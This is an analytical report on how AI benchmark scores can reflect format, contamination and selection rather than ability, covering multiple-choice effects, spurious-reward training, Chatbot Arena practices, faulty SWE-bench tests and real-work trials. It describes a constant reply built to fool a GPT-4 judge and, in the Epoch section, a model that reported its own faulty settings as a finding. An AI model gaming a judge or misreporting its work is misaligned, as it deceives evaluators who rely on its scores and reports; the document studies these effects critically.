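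Answer options often help weaker models most. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares 850 pairs of answers to questions about the news. Accuracy was 87% with options and about 71% without them. GPT-4o mini lost 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. The six models ranked in the same order in both formats, as did the leading models in *ORQA*. Chandak and colleagues compared more models, some with similar scores, which probably made changes in rank more likely. Multiple choice may be good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is a much less reliable measure of how much either knows.

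Lettered options can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a test in which a small Gemma model decided how urgently patients needed care. It was right 72% of the time in free text but only 55% with lettered options, mostly because it chose B when the answer was C. When the researchers shuffled which letter went with which decision, its score rose to 70%, so the original lettering accounted for most of the gap.

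*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six difficult medical cases, both with answer options and in free text. The verdicts differed between formats in 16 of the 42 pairs, with ten passes only in free text and six only with options. On a case about a degenerating neck, one model passed with options and all seven passed without them. Six cases are too few to support a general rule, and some of the differences may be the ordinary variation that Song and colleagues found when they repeated questions. Still, an evaluator cannot assume that the format with the lower score measures ability more accurately.

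### Padding an answer for an AI judge

When an AI model acts as the scorer, or judge, researchers can test it by changing something that should not matter, such as the length of a response, and counting how often the verdict changes. In the most extreme result, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, attacked the judge with a program that gave every request the same irrelevant reply, which they had designed to mislead it. The program reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified score by a genuine model was 57.5%, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on another, MT-Bench. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Constant replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time.

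Ordinary padding used to work fairly well on AI judges, but it has much less effect now. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that, beyond the changes expected by chance, extra length changed 16 verdicts in 100 when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, 2 with GPT-4o, and between 0 and 3 with five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in any of 21 judges, though the researchers used only one set of marking instructions and warn against generalising.

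Weaker judges are still easy to sway. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added a harmless, generic passage to responses and measured a bias of 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B, but only about 0.13 in the stronger MiniMax models. Developers who use a small, cheap model as a judge may therefore reward padding that a better judge would ignore. Even one of the MiniMax models changed 15% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses.

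Length bias was an obvious fault that researchers had complained about for years, and it has largely gone. Other biases still leave the newest judges about as easy to sway as GPT-4o was in 2024. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* covers twelve kinds of bias. Averaged over all of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, GPT-4o changed 8.7, and the typical 2026 judge changed 9.7.

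### Nonsense essays

Essay-scoring software for human students had similar weaknesses well before AI judges became common. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent years testing it. In 2012 he reported that e-rater, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) program, favoured long essays and ignored factual errors. Two years later, he and a group of students built the Babel generator, which turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial scoring programs, including e-rater, gave its essays high marks.

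ETS replied that e-rater was not meant to check facts, and that a human reader also marked the essays in its graduate admission test, the GRE. It also argued that a student would have to be a capable writer to follow Perelman's advice on impressing the software. The second argument has some force against the 2012 experiments, in which Perelman wrote the essays himself, but not against Babel, since a student could memorise its output without understanding it. ETS researchers later developed a filter to detect Babel essays.

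Human readers are the stronger defence, because anyone who reads a Babel essay carefully will see that it makes no sense. The same is true of the constant reply that GPT-4 rated highly. But human readers are a safeguard only if they have enough time, which Qing examiners rarely had.

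## Experiments that train a model towards a format

Xu Sanli's plan for mastering the examinations took a year of morning and evening assignments, but an AI model can get similar practice with very little extra training. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) trained a set of older models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, going through the questions once. The models' average MMLU score rose by 8.6 percentage points. The questions contained about 30 million tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), which is 0.003% more training for a model originally trained on a trillion tokens.

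### Equal practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. A developer who does it uses knowledge of what tests look like, but not the test questions themselves. Using those would be contamination. Some developers added questions with answers to their models' main training data, or rewrote other text in that format. Others tried several mixtures of data and kept the one that did best on benchmarks. The researchers consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

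They tested 56 models and divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. The main benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because newer models had often used more computation, the researchers fitted the scores to the formula

score = *r* + *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*.

Here *r* is the score from random guessing, *C* is the computation used in training, *c* is the amount of computation below which models do no better than chance, and *α* is how fast scores rise once *C* exceeds *c*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead over older ones trained with the same computation. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

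The researchers then trained every model on the same material before testing it again. The models went three times through the multiple-choice questions to prepare for MMLU, and three times through about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had this kind of training.

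Newer models might instead have memorised MMLU. To check, the researchers used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score as cloze tests. In a cloze test, evaluators don't show the model a list of options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. The researchers ran ARC and HellaSwag both as cloze tests and as lettered multiple choice, and also ran MMLU as a cloze test.

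| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 0.5 points |

Newer models outperformed older models trained with the same computation on lettered questions from ARC, but the lead disappeared when the same questions were asked in a different format. Memorising MMLU's answers would not have helped with the ARC questions. The newer models were better at multiple choice, but seem to have known no more than the older ones. This is some of the clearest evidence of format-driven performance.

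The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may learn some mathematics as well as how to format an answer. Equal training could therefore have closed a real gap in ability.

After the adjustment, models' progress since November 2023 for a given amount of computation looked about one-sixth as large. Models had still improved in another way, since newer ones could match much larger old ones and were cheaper to run. All of these models are several generations old, so the figures describe progress in 2023 and 2024, not current progress.

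### Rewards for a box, or for nothing

Developers now also train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each problem, and a program scores each response 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes responses that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.

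In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with much worse signals in place of the correct answer. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned a reward in training | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
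| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 points |
| Anything at all inside a box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers by coin toss raised the score almost three quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were newer than the model's training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little or got worse when the rewards were unrelated to correctness.

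A coin toss rewards good and bad responses equally often, so its effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attributed the remaining effect to clipping, a safety limit in the algorithm that stops an update from changing the model too much. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a limit of 20% on the change in any token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never restrains its increase. Over many updates, this strengthens the model's existing habits. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the bias with a choice between two equally good options. The algorithm drifted towards whichever option the model already preferred, while a standard older algorithm behaved as expected.

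The Qwen model wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. The responses with code were correct much more often than those without. After training with random rewards, the model wrote code in up to 95.6% of its responses. Shao and colleagues also got part of the gain without training, by making the model begin every response with a sentence about using Python. This raised its score to 64.4%, but the same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.8% to 15.2%.

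However, code explained only part of the improvement. When the researchers withheld rewards from responses containing Python, rewarding a box no longer raised the MATH-500 score, but rewarding wrong answers still raised it as much as before.

### A starting score that was too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that much of the reported gain was not real. They looked at seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated how well the models did before training. *Spurious Rewards* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, but other published tests put it at about 64%. With that higher starting score, the random rewards would have added only 6 or 7 points. In several of the other papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a proper test.

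The low starting score seems largely due to format. Wu and colleagues tested the same model with and without its chat template, the standard markers that surround a user's message. It scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' model scored about 71% after training with random rewards, no better than the untrained model without the template. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they also describe an irrelevant prompt that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points.

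Chandak and colleagues took their better starting scores from other publications because, as far as they knew, nobody had released the trained models. A better test might also have raised the scores after training, so the gains may have been larger than they seemed. The critique shows that the gains were poorly measured, but not that they were zero. It also doesn't explain why the same training did so little for Llama.

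### Half-remembered problems

Wu and colleagues thought that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It completed none of the problems word for word on a benchmark released after the model.

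They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes, and repeated the training. Correct rewards improved the Qwen model steadily. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. The researchers attributed the five-step gains to the model learning the format. They concluded that the random rewards had mainly helped the model to retrieve answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) takes the same view and looks in Qwen's layers for the mechanism behind this retrieval.

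The completion test is strong evidence of contamination, but it is less clear that contamination caused most of the gain. The new problems were also a different type from those in MATH-500. They were pure arithmetic, with answers running to many decimal places, and the researchers had to reward close answers because the model almost never got one exactly right. A habit that helps with word problems might not help with this kind of arithmetic.

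*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that random rewards can help even without contamination, because a strong model produces few wrong responses and chance rewards therefore do less damage. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Chen and colleagues also found that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The review considers the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

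### Ability the model already had

These results can also be read more favourably. Rewarding a model at random, or for putting any answer in a box, teaches it no mathematics, so if it solves more problems afterwards, it must already have had most of what it needed. On this view, the score before training understated the model's ability, and format practice corrected the score. Shao and colleagues originally leaned this way, suggesting that reinforcement learning on this scale brings out abilities that a model already has.

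The study of equal practice also supports this reading. Before practice, all the models in an old family called Pythia scored no better than chance on MMLU, as if they had learned none of the material. After practice, they scored about as well as models from the newer Qwen 1.5 family would have with the same computation. After practising on 64,000 examples, older models in general began to show signs of knowledge at about a twentieth of the computation needed without practice. The practice questions came from other tests, and a model could hardly have learned all 57 MMLU subjects from them.

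In the latest experiments, reported in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two copies of OLMo 2, whose developers publish copies of the model saved throughout its training. One copy was from the end of its general training and the other from slightly later, after five billion tokens of more selective material. They trained both copies on identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each, and then tested them on newly generated mathematics problems.

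| Copy that wrote the responses | Copy that trained on them | Score before | Average gain | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Since the problems were new, the model could not have memorised their answers. The two copies received the same training signal, so the difference between them must come from what each had learned before. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can reveal ability that a model does not yet use reliably.

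They also trained a still later copy on gibberish, replacing each question with random tokens but keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. This is about as close as training can get to practising a form without content. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, the score never went above 23%. Some of the improvement may have come only from the model learning to finish its working and put a number on the marked line, in which case the 20.5% understated its ability at arithmetic.

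The best runs make these results look stronger than they are. The later copy gained an average of 13.7 points with its own responses and 4.5 with the earlier copy's responses, although one run with the earlier copy's responses reached 80%. To find that run among the 16, a developer would have to test each one against the correct answers, so getting the 80% would still depend on having those answers.

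A model that could always do the arithmetic but didn't put the result in the box is like Model C in the earlier example, which lost marks for omitting letters. Practice gives it marks it deserved. A model that recovers a memorised solution to MATH-500 also had something "already there", but not the ability the test was meant to measure. The argument from existing ability is therefore convincing for the new problems and much less so for Qwen on MATH-500. It also doesn't justify comparing a model that has practised with one that hasn't. Giving both models the same practice removes that unfairness, but not the effect of memorised answers on their scores.

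### How a scoring rule teaches guessing

Practice can also teach a model when to answer. On most benchmarks, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns nothing. If a model has any chance *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average, which is more than it would get for admitting ignorance. In the Qing examinations, the candidate who wrote that he would not presume to guess failed because of it.

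An evaluator can change this by deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

on average, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should then stay silent, because guessing would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. One that is 90% sure should answer, for an expected 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points.

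Model A in the earlier example could answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing and reached 70 by guessing the rest. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, it would score 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, while a model that got the same 60 right and answered "I don't know" to the rest would still score 60.

Reinforcement learning can turn this incentive into a habit. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, and that a model writes ten responses to a hard question. In eight it says that it does not know, one is a wrong guess and one is a lucky guess. The average reward is 0.1, so the lucky guess is 0.9 above average and each of the others is 0.1 below. Together, the two guesses are 0.8 above average and the eight admissions are 0.8 below, so training makes the model guess more. If a wrong guess instead loses three points, the average falls to −0.2.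 The two guesses are then 1.6 below average in total and the eight admissions are 1.6 above, so training makes the model admit ignorance more often.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models still state falsehoods with confidence because developers tune them to do well on tests, where guessing improves scores. They want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to change their scoring, because adding separate tests of honesty would leave the incentive to guess in place. They also argue that some errors arise during initial training when a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate responses often prefer confident ones, which would teach models the same habit even without benchmarks.

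Some evaluators already penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a knowledge benchmark called AA-Omniscience, on which a wrong answer cancels out a correct one and declining to answer scores zero. This corresponds to *t* = 0.5. The firm also reports how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, as a share of the questions it does not get right.

Models differ greatly on this measure. In spring 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. Another version had a rate of 22%.

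A model can have a low guessing rate and still answer few questions correctly. By September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a score of 43 after penalties. These figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%, a guessing rate of roughly 73%. Its score was still within a point of the best because it answered so many questions correctly. A wrong answer is also not always a sign of bad judgment, since under this rule a model that is 60% sure should answer, and will be wrong 40% of the time.

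These figures do not show why some models guess much more than others. All the large developers face the usual benchmarks, where a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer, so that incentive alone cannot explain the gap between 17% for Grok 4.20 and roughly 73% for Claude Fable 5.1. The models also differ in size, training data, effort settings and how their developers taught them to decline. To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without a penalty for wrong answers and compare how often they guess.

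## What public leaderboards and real work show

Outsiders cannot run that experiment on commercial models because they cannot retrain them, but they can observe how the models rank on public leaderboards and how well they do real work. The best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, has no answer key. A visitor types in any request, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Visitors keep asking new things, so a developer cannot simply list the questions in advance the way Xu Sanli listed exam topics.

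The Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players who have not all met each other. If models A and B have scores *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, A should win a share of the votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

### The best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that developers could test unreleased models on the Arena under false names and publish only the score of the one they chose. In March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 such models on the main Arena and another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for images. In the first three months of the year, Google had ten on the main Arena, a startup called Reka had one,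 and university laboratories had none. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the Llama 4 model that had done well on the Arena was not the one Meta released.

Choosing the best of several scores helps a developer even if all the models are equally good, because each score comes from a limited number of votes and so depends partly on luck. If luck moves scores with a standard deviation of σ, the highest score among identical models will be too high by an average of about 0.56σ for two models, 1.5σ for ten and 2σ for 27. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points, which suggests that σ was about 11. With 27 identical copies, a developer could therefore expect the best score to be about 21 points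 too high.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes this, arguing that the two scores were within each other's margin of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best score exploits that noise. LMArena's stronger point is that the advantage fades as new visitors vote on the published model. It puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

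LMArena also objected to a simulation in the paper, and it has a good case. It says that the researchers picked the spread of scores arbitrarily, and the simulated gain depends almost entirely on that spread. Singh and colleagues give the gain as about 100 points from ten models in one place and about 50 points from 20 models in another, which would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively.

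New votes do not remove the advantage when the models really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is convincing if Arena visitors want the same things as the model's eventual users. If they don't, the developer will have found the version that best suits Arena visitors, and more votes will only confirm its score.

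The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair. Singh and colleagues describe it as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer can submit as many models as the system can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. LMArena did agree that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, which suggests that selection does affect scores.

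### Learning from the voters

Private testing also gives developers more of the visitors' requests. When Singh and colleagues ran three models instead of one, their share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the Arena, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. The paper's figure, 8.9% in the version with these estimates, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other models with downloadable weights brings it to 38.6%.

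Some models also appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. This is reasonable for a website, but it gives the leading developers more material to learn from.

Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps a model by training copies of one on different mixtures of data. As the Arena's share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. The model had evidently learned something about the requests Arena visitors make, or the responses that win, rather than becoming much more capable in general.

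LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests judged by an AI instead of human voters. The researchers chose it because its results correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's. But a close correlation across existing models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. The experiment is good evidence that training on the data can raise an ArenaHard score, but it does not show how far any company has climbed the Arena by doing so.

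### Longer answers and tidier layout

Human voters can also favour a response for its appearance. Three of the Arena's researchers, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), tried to remove this effect in *Does Style Matter?* by adding differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula. A vote could then depend on the responses' length and their use of headings, lists and bold type, as well as on the strength of the models. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect.

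After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small models, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The small models had apparently ranked higher before partly because their responses were long and well organised.

Some of those votes may have been deserved. A response can be longer because it answers more of the question, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. The researchers worked from votes on whatever the models happened to write, so they could not tell useful length from padding. The change in ranking is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the models' performance on the Arena came from format. The padding experiments on AI judges avoid this problem.

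### Correct code that fails

Even a benchmark that scores responses by running them, rather than by taste, can stop being a useful measure. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the description and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes all of the tests, which it has not seen. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then stopped reporting scores on it because many of the tests were faulty and models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

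OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details the description does not require | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description does not mention | 18.8% |
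| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. Another task comes from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

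The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI audited. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who solved every task except these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score that honest work could achieve. The true limit may be somewhat different, because some of the faulty tasks were extremely difficult but not impossible, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

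Faulty tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original programmers' fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the fix, including line numbers.

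These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points it added to their scores. The faulty tests allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one task, which involved the software Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter was introduced in about version 4.1 of Django. If the model passed all 31 through such knowledge, contamination added 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. It may have guessed some of the missing details, so 6.2 points is a high estimate for these tasks. Recall may also have helped with sound tasks, but nobody could tell that from the result.

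OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In its contamination test, the company found fewer and milder cases with SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But when OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, so moving to a less contaminated benchmark had not solved the problem of faulty tests.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks. These reported contamination, poor documentation, developers gaming the results, and tests that did not measure what their makers claimed. The review usefully catalogues what goes wrong, but it cannot establish what share of benchmarks is faulty, because it collected studies designed to find faults.

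The research group Epoch AI has begun to grade benchmarks one at a time, which might eventually provide that share. It labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed". According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, in October 2026 it graded one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four. Eight benchmarks are far too few to generalise from, but it is striking that an outside group could not check four of them.

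### Equal scores, unequal work

Epoch AI also combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To compare such scores with real work, it gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. People then grade the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

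*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the first full round, which tested six models on 11 tasks. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. A month later, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared them on Epoch's tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

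A company choosing between the two by their index scores would have missed a large difference. But the average covers only 11 tasks, so a few results can move it a lot. A model that earned full marks on two tasks where its rival earned nothing would lead by 18 points if they tied on the rest. The October results also fit the index well. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, and they tied on Epoch's tasks.

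The 17 points could have several causes. One developer might have given its model more practice at benchmark formats, its training data might have contained more of the questions, or the models might be good at different things. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the earlier models' scores down by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Two models can therefore have similar overall scores and differ on a particular job even if neither developer gamed the benchmark. Each of these causes would produce similar benchmark scores and unequal work, so the two results are not enough to identify which one applies.

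The models' mistakes give some reason to think that benchmarks and real work require different skills. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, despite having plenty of examples to follow. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the main findings. Most benchmark questions specify what the model should find out, whereas deciding this was part of the work at Epoch.

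Hand grading mattered here because the models rated their own output above better work by people, so an AI judge might have given them much higher marks. Hong and colleagues warn that even with hand grading, a model may score 65% on a rubric by meeting the easier requirements, so the score does not mean that 65% of the job is done. Every result would still have needed revision. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average may stay low even as the models take over more of the work.

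### From six projects to about a hundred

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. In the first test, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%). About 46% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete work.

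Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which would be about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Better formatting can hardly explain a rise this large. An agent may improve by learning to deliver complete files in the right form, but a client would count that as part of the job. The agent has no multiple-choice answers to pick from, and a building plan with a missing room is unacceptable however tidy its layout. Developers can have agents practise on similar projects, but an agent that then completes new ones to a professional standard has acquired the competence the index is meant to measure.

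The results also suggest that benchmarks are of some use as a guide to work. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart, and they did about equally well on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2, which scored higher on the index, did about twice as well on the projects. Three models is a small sample, but their order on fixed-format tests matched their order on paid work.

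A model can complete 41% of a set of professional projects but none of Epoch's tasks to the standard of an employee. The jobs differ in that a freelance project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, while Epoch's tasks require models to gather much of the context themselves.

### Problems nobody had solved

The best evidence that AI systems do more than recall and rearrange answers comes from mathematics, because a model's training data can't contain the solution to a problem nobody has solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992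 and 2025.

djbinder found no sign that AI models get such results by being good only at finding counterexamples. That could be an easier route, because a program can try huge numbers of cases and stop at the first that works. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Memory presumably helped, since the models were trained on an enormous amount of published mathematics, but a model that uses known theorems to prove a new one still has to find the proof.

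Marking is harder without an answer key. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 within a day. These were about 2% of the papers, but a day is very little time to read 722 papers, and in some fields only 20 or 30 people in the world can follow the work. Writing a proof in a formal language avoids much of this difficulty, because a program can check every step without being influenced by length or confident prose. People then only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Translating a long proof into such a language used to take teams of people years, but Anthropic reports that its new model did this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

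Solved problems are poor evidence of reliability, however. They show that the systems can sometimes do original mathematics, but calculating a success rate would also require counting the problems they attempted and failed to solve. They also aren't much evidence of how well the systems do other work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery while it had the highest mathematics score on Epoch's index.

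## How evaluators can detect format-driven scores

Few evaluators can afford to have people grade real projects, but they can learn a lot by changing a test slightly and running it again. New questions can show whether a model memorised the answers, and a new format can show whether its score depended on the old one. A developer who reports a high score on unseen questions has therefore addressed memorisation, but not dependence on the format.

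### A thousand new sums

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI suspected that models had memorised GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had people write a new set designed to match it, GSM1k, without help from AI.

A lower score on the new set would have meant little if its problems were harder, so the researchers spent most of their effort matching the difficulty. They told the writers how many steps each problem should take. Other people solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks, and the researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8%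 of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

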